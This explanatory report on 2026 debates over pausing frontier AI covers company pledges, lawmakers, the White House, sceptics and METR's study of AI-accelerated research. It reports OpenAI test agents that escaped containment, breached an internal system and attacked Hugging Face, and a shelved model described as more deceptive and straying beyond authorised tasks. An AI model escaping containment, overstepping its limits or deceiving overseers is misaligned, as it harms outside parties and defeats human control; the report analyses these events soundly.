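The company has since moved some way back towards a conditional promise. The Anthropic Institute said "we expect" to slow down or pause if others verifiably do so. This statement had left Trazzi dissatisfied, but it impressed a contributor to the legal publication Lawfare, who read it as a market leader announcing that it was prepared to halt work on its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably did the same. That reading is generous, since "we expect" falls short of a promise, but it is right about the direction.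 In February the company had been giving reasons against pausing alone, and in the later statement it named circumstances in which it would probably pause with others.

### The legislators' letter of 3 September

Three state legislators who had already passed laws on AI safety responded to the companies' requests for government action by asking them not to wait for it. They were Scott Wiener of the California Senate, Alex Bores of the New York Assembly and Daniel Didech of the Illinois House of Representatives.

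*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the framework among themselves, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. It would last until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capabilities. The five signatories thought such coordinated slowdowns were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe.

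The lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and they believed the companies had the technical knowledge and moral responsibility to begin. They did not want the framework to replace laws. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, links the appeal to new reports about the Hugging Face attack and to OpenAI's unveiling of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls "critical" for cybersecurity.

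The signatories knew the subject well. Wiener wrote California's SB 53, Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Didech wrote the Illinois law that requires outside safety auditors. Anthropic had supported all three laws. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained that the company had at first preferred transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. He had feared that stricter rules written too early would impose pointless work and miss the real dangers. Legislators could later use the evidence from these disclosures to write rules aimed at the worst risks.

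Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have replied publicly to the letter. Amodei's essay nine days later shares much with it, including outside verification and common limits on progress. The important difference is that the legislators wanted the companies to negotiate at once and let the law catch up, while Amodei thought the coordination that mattered most would need government support. His caution has a legal basis, because a letter from five state legislators cannot protect a company from federal antitrust law. But the companies could have answered by naming the terms they would accept if the law allowed them to agree.

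### What the companies did

OpenAI's first visible sacrifice was to put off selling shares to the public. In May the press had reported that it was preparing a sale, possibly for September. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported on 12 September that Altman had ruled out 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" and spoke of "what is going to be required for safety and alignment". Staying private spares OpenAI some shareholder pressure at a time when it may want to put safety before revenue. But the delay doesn't slow any training run, and companies also postpone share sales for ordinary commercial reasons.

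Stronger evidence came at the end of the month, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Giving up a flagship product is expensive, especially when a rival is about to launch one. But OpenAI had already trained the model, so this was the restraint Huang had recommended at Dreamforce rather than the halt to training the marchers wanted.

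Both companies released stronger models in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reported that it scored 174 on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gain of five points in roughly two months was not a slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after Fable 5.2, and about seven weeks after news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases, which may be true even though the intervals still look short from outside.

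The November releases are imperfect evidence of whether the companies kept their September promises. A company may spend months on a model, and Anthropic had probably begun work on Claude Fable 5.2 before Amodei published his essay. His plan also allowed for progress that would "still seem fast". What the companies did about models they had not yet trained is better evidence.

Anthropic eventually took concrete steps to slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives these dates and also describes a second measure. For 14 days after training a model that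 advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making later models more capable.

The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. Amodei called it a "first small step" and an experiment. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research and older models to improve capabilities. Amodei proposed that the law require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

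Olle Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop altogether, found the offer almost absurd. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He optimistically assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks, far short of the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would come to 12 to 18 months, which is close. The time gained would be less than either total, because researchers could keep working with the older models. Still, judging by these totals, the legal proposal seems serious and the voluntary version mostly a demonstration.

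Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November, at $83 each, and the offering drew another protest that day. On the day of the September march, Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' writings, had drawn attention to the coming sale. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, and asked why anyone should then let the industry police itself.

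The sale gave Anthropic a reason to keep growing that OpenAI lacked, having put off its own sale for at least the rest of the year, but it does not prove that Amodei was insincere. The shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day he disclosed the delay and the waiting period. One morning's price is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not expect either measure to harm the business much.

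### Waiting for government

By the end of November, Amodei (2026) had made a more detailed request in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports two further conditions: states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

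The federal government had by then taken some small steps. According to Amodei, the White House had advocated measures similar to his embedded evaluators in an "Accord on Super Intelligence", and it had agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described legislation in Congress as largely stalled, but expected more activity once the Democrats took control of both chambers in January. A bill would still have to get past a president who had dismissed calls for regulation.

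There is a good case for waiting for such a law instead of stopping alone. If Anthropic stopped training tomorrow, its customers and many of its researchers could go to companies that had not stopped. The frontier would keep advancing without one of its more cautious developers. Altman's warning that some rivals might refuse to slow down also applies to voluntary agreements, since the companies most willing to sign are probably the ones that least need restraining. A law would also bind unwilling companies, and it would let elected officials, rather than a few executives, decide how much risk the public should bear.

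Amodei also believes that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in it. A company that left the frontier would have less of this influence, though Amodei concedes that a company can have some of it without being in the lead. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic draws others into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, which is a bad bargain if even the best practices are inadequate, as he thinks they are.

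The antitrust argument is more contested. The Lawfare contributor held that legal uncertainty discourages companies from cooperating on safety, whether or not the danger of prosecution is real, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to organise safety talks while Washington lacked real leadership. An exemption would be convenient for the largest companies, which could use it to agree on other things. But companies can want legal protection for selfish reasons and still need it, and a narrow exemption for a supervised pause would address much of the suspicion.

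The marchers reply that asking for a law does not commit a company to anything if no law comes, so the company can go on training for as long as Congress fails to act. The marchers had also tried to answer in advance the companies' main objection, that a lone pause might do harm. An executive who promised a conditional pause would not have to stop alone.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason would be much weaker if Chinese companies paused too, and the marchers' condition covered every major AI company in the world. The other two would still apply even if everyone agreed to stop. So he disagrees with the marchers about more than the risk of stopping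 alone, which is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic Institute's expectation that the company would pause if others verifiably did. He also promised, in brackets, that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise doesn't depend on rivals or governments, but Anthropic alone would decide when it applied.

Some critics would pause first and use the pause to obtain an agreement, whereas Amodei and Altman treat an agreement as the condition for slowing down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing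 to China. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China would allow without a deal.

The companies' objection does apply to the unconditional pause that the marchers asked for in San Francisco in September, because Anthropic had argued in February against stopping while rivals carry on. But Altman's experience supports the marchers' doubt that Washington would act in time. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra between 2023, when he testified, and September 2026, when he complained that Congress had not acted.

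## The opponents of a pause and the sceptics of the warnings

Amodei and Altman at least agreed with the marchers that AI was moving too fast, but President Trump and several other technology executives did not. They wanted development to continue because they expected great benefits from it and feared that China would otherwise take the lead. Other critics distrust the AI companies as much as the marchers do, but they also distrust the warnings. They think talk of extinction makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are and draws attention away from people AI already harms.

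### What a delay would cost

The administration promises "a new Golden Age of innovation, human flourishing, and technological achievement" on its website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The president's orders listed there include one on using AI to find cures for childhood cancer and another launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI.

Amodei was more specific about the benefits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He described economic growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries as a dream scenario. If those economies would otherwise grow by 4 percent a year, delaying the boom by a year would leave them about 13 percent poorer at any later point in it.

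The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute where Trazzi once worked, weighed such benefits against the risk of catastrophe in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive today will die without an enormous advance in medicine. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence led to treatments that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

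Few people would accept a 97 percent chance of death on those terms. The calculation counts only people alive now, not the later generations that extinction would prevent. A patient also consents to surgery, while most of humanity has had no say in whether anyone builds superintelligence. These are disagreements about values, and better forecasts would not settle them.

Another, more practical reply is that the marchers want a pause, whereas this calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it. About 60 million people, or 0.75 percent of the world's 8 billion, die each year. Even if a year's delay deprives them of their chance of a very long life, on Bostrom's assumptions it is still worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could lower it greatly. Doctors and scientists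 could also keep using existing models during a pause, so they would lose only what newer ones would have added.

Bostrom's more detailed models allow for progress in safety research. He concludes from them that the best course is often to move quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then pause briefly before putting it to full use. He and the marchers therefore disagree mainly on the factual question of whether researchers would learn more from a pause now or from a shorter one later, with better AI systems to study.

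### Learning by building

Some technology executives doubt that safety requires any delay. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Dreamforce audience that speed and safety can go together (Herrera, 2026, *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote the same day that AI laboratories have a natural incentive to make their systems safe.

Engineers do learn a great deal from products in use. Customers find faults that no test revealed, and a company that sells something dangerous can expect to lose business and face lawsuits. Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause proposals supports Huang here, since researchers could not have studied the misbehaviour of today's models before anyone had built them.

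But this method works best when failures are small and the company bears the losses. The attack on Hugging Face harmed an outside company, and no customer could have prevented it by choosing a safer product. If the marchers are right about extinction, the worst failure would leave nobody to learn from it. The optimists' argument depends on whether smaller failures will come first as warnings, which is a factual question.

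In a walking interview with Herrera on the conference's opening day, Benioff dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, but compared the industry's problems to the early mistakes of social media. He wanted companies to answer for their products "before people are hurt", and cited *kuleana*, a Hawaiian idea of personal responsibility. He proposed a ranking of companies by ethical standards, modelled on the Fortune 500.

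Benioff declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies. He preferred to rely on product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay when their defective products injure people. He thought it could hold AI companies to account as it does car makers.

Liability can make companies more careful in advance, but a court normally acts only after somebody has suffered harm. Liability is also a poor remedy for a disaster too large for the company to pay for. Benioff also said that only the companies know what is happening in their laboratories. He took this as a reason for them to hold themselves responsible, but it is at least as good a reason to send in outside inspectors. His company invests in some AI developers and sells a joint product with Anthropic, so it would probably lose money if their progress stopped.

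In another interview that week, ABC7 San Francisco's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff touts AI for all* (2026), Benioff said that AI should be accessible to everyone, not just a select few. This is compatible with a pause, which would only delay better models.

The French technology magazine LeMagIT concluded in *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) that the leaders at the conference had unanimously rejected slowing down. It places Altman with Huang and Benioff among those who preferred self-regulation to legal constraints, and says that Amodei left the door slightly open. But Herrera reports that Altman told Benioff on stage that companies should pace development so that safety stays ahead of capabilities, and that Amodei also argued for pacing. Herrera's account fits what both men had written in the previous days. So "unanimously" is fair only if it means that none of the leaders offered to stop.

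### The race with China

Trump saw competition with China as the strongest reason to continue AI development. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, he told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins". He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", without explaining whom he meant. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he believed China would overtake the United States. He thought that an emergency session of Congress to regulate AI would cause the country to lose the race.

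This argument is powerful because AI may speed up its own development. A country with a lead of a few months might keep extending it, and could use its advantage in weapons and espionage as well as in trade. If that country were China, Americans would depend on the restraint of an authoritarian government. Amodei shares this fear, although he wants a slowdown.

One reply is that Trump's own description leaves room for a pause. He told reporters on the flight home that the United States was leading "by a lot", and a country with a large lead can give up some of it and still be ahead. The marchers would also question what he means by winning, since if nobody can control the most advanced systems, the country that builds them first gains nothing and may be the first harmed.

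Johnson's objection is strongest against the September demand, which, unlike July's, did not depend on China. The size of the American lead and whether China would match a pause are questions of fact. But two people who agreed on both could still disagree about whether a world dominated by China is worse than a greater chance of losing control of AI, and about how much of one danger to accept to reduce the other.

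### The federal government's answer

Amodei and Altman had asked Washington for rules. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China. Vice President JD Vance was more cautious that day, saying that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly". But he found it strange that so many companies were begging for regulation, which he called "a bit of a Trojan horse". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports both responses.

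David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, told the executives to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that he supported their decision if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that they were worried about lawsuits, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their products could expose them to enormous claims. He argued that product liability should discipline the industry, rather than a system in which companies need official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

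That is hard to reconcile with what the White House had proposed six months earlier. In March 2026, just before Trazzi's first march, it published a framework for Congress that would set AI policy nationally. As Campbell reported, Trump encouraged Congress to strengthen protections for children and to limit the liability of AI companies. Ahmed Banafa, a technology expert at San José State University, compared the liability limit to Section 230, the law that shields social media companies from lawsuits over what their users post. He thought the country was still suffering from that lack of accountability. Limiting AI companies' liability would weaken the one restraint that Sacks recommended in September.

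The administration had nevertheless become more active on safety during the year. In June, Trump signed an order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) considered the change drastic. Officials also circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for the companies with the most advanced models, but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

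On 29 September, twelve days after the march, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and a non-binding accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the heads of the president's AI task force and company leaders agreed on 3 December on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, and gave the companies until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

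The marchers had asked for independent auditors in March, so this part of the accord goes some way towards meeting their demand. But it still relies on companies to keep a voluntary promise, and there is no limit on training for auditors to enforce. The independence of the government's own experts is also in some doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the federal centre for AI safety, a division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Staff who answer to politicians intent on winning a race may find it harder to say that a model is too dangerous.

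Congress was less united than the White House. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called on 13 September for decisive action to slow development. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and thought significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident. The Democrats' victory in November made closer scrutiny likely. In a note to clients, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised AI companies to prepare for that scrutiny and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. This is sensible legal advice, but it gives chief executives another reason not to make the public promise that Trazzi's group had wanted since March.

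### Whether a pause protects the leading companies

Sacks had accused Anthropic of fearing competition well before Amodei called for a slowdown. In July he objected to attempts to label Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, as products of stolen technology. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He pointed out that the American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

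The same suspicion applies to a slowdown. The frontier companies already have the best models, the most customers and the money to satisfy complicated rules. If they helped to write those rules, they could make it hard for a newcomer to catch up. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, and the administration called the request "moat-digging".

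By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI down, and base their complaint on the companies' public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint cites both Amodei's view that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

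Although the suit's allegations are unproven, the case shows the weakness in Sacks's advice. As he said, a company can slow its own training without permission, but companies that agree to slow down together risk a similar suit, and the administration opposed the exemption that would have protected them.

Unlike the arrangement that Sacks and the consumers fear, the marchers' pause would let weaker companies catch up with the leaders, because it would stop only the training of models beyond the current frontier. A pause in San Francisco alone would have been even worse for OpenAI and Anthropic. A badly written pause could still protect incumbents, for example if it banned all large training runs, including those of companies far behind. Whether a pause would protect incumbents is a factual question about the design of its rules, but how much competition a society should give up for safety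 is a question of values.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people in San Francisco had a simpler suspicion, that the executives wanted their industry to control the rules meant to restrain it. On 14 September, three days before the march, Gazetteer SF's *What should we make of the AI doomsday campaign?* (2026) described a weekend of online argument about Amodei's essay and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Cydney Hayes, who wrote this part of the column, noticed both conservatives and progressives using the phrase "regulatory capture" for this suspicion. She described Amodei's antitrust proposal as a request to form "a legal cartel".

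Hayes gave two explanations for the warnings. The generous one was that people inside the companies had seen something frightening and were trying in good faith to balance their consciences and their commercial interests. The cynical one was that two companies preparing to sell shares wanted more control over prices and profits, to make up for poor finances and a bubble that might burst. She expected the truth to be somewhere between the two.

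The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a broader version of the charge in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who promise paradise from AI and people who predict extinction both believe the technology is about to become immensely powerful, and that this belief helps the companies. An investor who hears that a product might end the world may conclude that it is worth a great deal of money, and politicians may conclude that only the people who built it understand it well enough to advise them.

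The companies' requests give some support to the cynics. Amodei and Altman asked for common rules and joint action, which would put each company at little disadvantage to its rivals, and Amodei rejected the measure that would hurt them most, a halt to training. But poor finances do not explain Anthropic's behaviour well, since the company was already making a profit. OpenAI had also just put off its share sale, with Altman citing safety, which would be odd if the warnings were meant to sell shares.

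Coxon's warning is even harder to explain as advertising, because he said that neither company was acting responsibly and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Many AI company employees had also signed the July petition for an international framework, and Trazzi's group wants to stop the companies' most important work. Sacks's theory about lawsuits also contradicts the marketing theory, because executives would have little reason to fear being sued over a devastating cyberattack if their products could not carry one out.

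A danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit. The executives' motives matter in deciding whether to trust them to write the rules, and the sceptics and the marchers have much in common on that question. Judging how dangerous the models are requires evidence from tests and incidents, preferably collected by people with no financial stake in the companies.

### The argument that present harms come first

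Bender and Hanna also want the public to pay more attention to what companies and governments already do with AI. Employers use it to replace workers or make their jobs worse, and officials use it to watch people and to make decisions about them that are hard to challenge. The data centres behind it use a lot of electricity and water. For many San Francisco residents, the most obvious effect of the AI boom was rising rents, which the mayor had called an emergency.

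There is a good case for starting with these problems. They are hurting people now, and governments already know something about housing, labour law and privacy. A mayor who spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for tenants. Politicians may even prefer the distant subject, because it doesn't require them to confront a local employer or landlord.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached similar priorities by a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because businesses and institutions are slow to reorganise their work. They think people can keep control of AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They would make society more resilient to accidents and attacks rather than restrict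 who can build advanced models, which they believe concentrates power.

Their account of slow adoption may well be right for most of the economy, but it is less reassuring about models that can do damage before anyone has adopted them. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not depend on thousands of businesses reorganising first. It also counts against the idea that warnings about AI agents concern only the future.

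Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of catastrophe makes people less worried about AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were generally more concerned about the immediate harms. The experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, so they do not show whether the two subjects compete for a legislature's time, where competition is most likely.

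The marchers can reply that the same companies are responsible for both kinds of harm, and that a public able to stop a training run could also more easily demand lower energy use or protection for workers. The July march had already brought together opponents of data centres and people worried about extinction. But residents who care most about rents or jobs still have good reason to want separate measures.

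Some of this disagreement would disappear if people agreed on how likely a catastrophe is. The rest comes from how they weigh definite harm to their neighbours against a small or uncertain chance of harm to everyone, and from how much they think they owe to people not yet born.

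## How close is the danger the marchers fear?

The marchers' fear is based on three claims about AI models: that they are very capable, for example at breaking into computer networks; that they sometimes act against their instructions; and, most seriously, that they could take control, meaning that people would try to stop them and fail. All three would have to be true for AI to escape human control. But criminals or a hostile state could cause a catastrophe with a capable model whose safeguards had failed, even if the model obeyed every order.

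By 17 September 2026, there was strong public evidence that models were very capable and sometimes overstepped their instructions. Nobody had shown that a model could take control, and nobody has since. But later evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research a lot, so there may be less time to prepare than most experts thought in September.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs an online hub where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

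According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI software that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, and AI agents then reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Dubach's timeline dates the first recovered action in the attack to 9 July and the entry into Hugging Face's live systems to 11 July. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, the attacking agents had been active for about four and a half days, including two and a half inside the company's systems.

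The known harm was small. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had affected unrelated customer-facing models, datasets or software packages. The customer records the agents read contained only technical information about searches. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace many of its credentials. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

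OpenAI said in a technical report that it had been testing how well its agents could hack. It had disabled safeguards for the test and relied on a closed environment to contain the agents. They got out and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI described the attack as a byproduct of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

In May, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents began using one of the company's internal systems to communicate with one another, which the company had not expected. In early July they compromised and overloaded that system, causing an outage, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI investigated the outage and discovered the internal breach. The company had some warning, although it may not have understood the cause in time.

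Many headlines called the agents "rogue", but Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, adding that the agent had in effect cheated. He is right that nothing in the published accounts points to a goal beyond passing the test. But the marchers fear systems that pursue a goal, malicious or not, by means nobody approved, and in this case the means included an attack on a company that had no part in the test.

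The incident is good evidence that agents can overstep their limits and that a leading AI developer can fail to contain them. It is much weaker evidence that AI could take control. Hugging Face's staff noticed the attack and shut the agents out within days of their arrival. The agents were also running without safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products.

### What else people knew in September

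OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, played no part in the Hugging Face attack but was more capable still. Before the release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company later confirmed the rating. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

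In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on challenges rated Easy, from 15 to 30 percent on Medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on Hard ones. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, Elite.

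The UK government's AI Security Institute had already found that AI models' hacking ability was growing faster than it expected. It measures this ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly a threefold increase per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase per year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that newer models had then exceeded that trend.

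There was less public evidence on whether AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company was handing a growing share of its development work to AI. The company wrote "we are not there yet" about a system that could design its own successor without people, but it thought such a system could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Anthropic's public risk report of August acknowledged that AI was greatly speeding up development, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

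On the day of the march, people had good reason to worry about cyberattacks. The case for fearing an AI takeover depended much more on how quickly the models would improve.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed outside study of that question appeared seven weeks after the march. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

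METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That judgement covers well-specified tasks, the kind with a clear right answer. METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of test results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

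| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later growth look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to these tests less than other developers do.

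METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but was very uncertain about that figure. It thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures became two to three times as fast when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. A new training method can therefore produce a jump of this size without AI doing the research.

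The study also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. These precautions make METR's judgement more credible, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

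Results from public models suggest the same. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Once models can do nearly every task in a test, a better model can barely raise the score, so the test may miss further progress.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research, rather than more computing power, is a plausible cause.

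In early November the company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on its observations of current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought the findings showed Anthropic had already met the threshold.

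Anthropic had been less sure in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's August statement that the factor was below 2 with the confidential version that METR read. In the confidential version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but "not yet" gave the public a more reassuring picture in the month before the march.

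Anthropic's early warning threshold measures speed, so crossing it does not mean that any particular model is dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then.

### Could the acceleration feed on itself?

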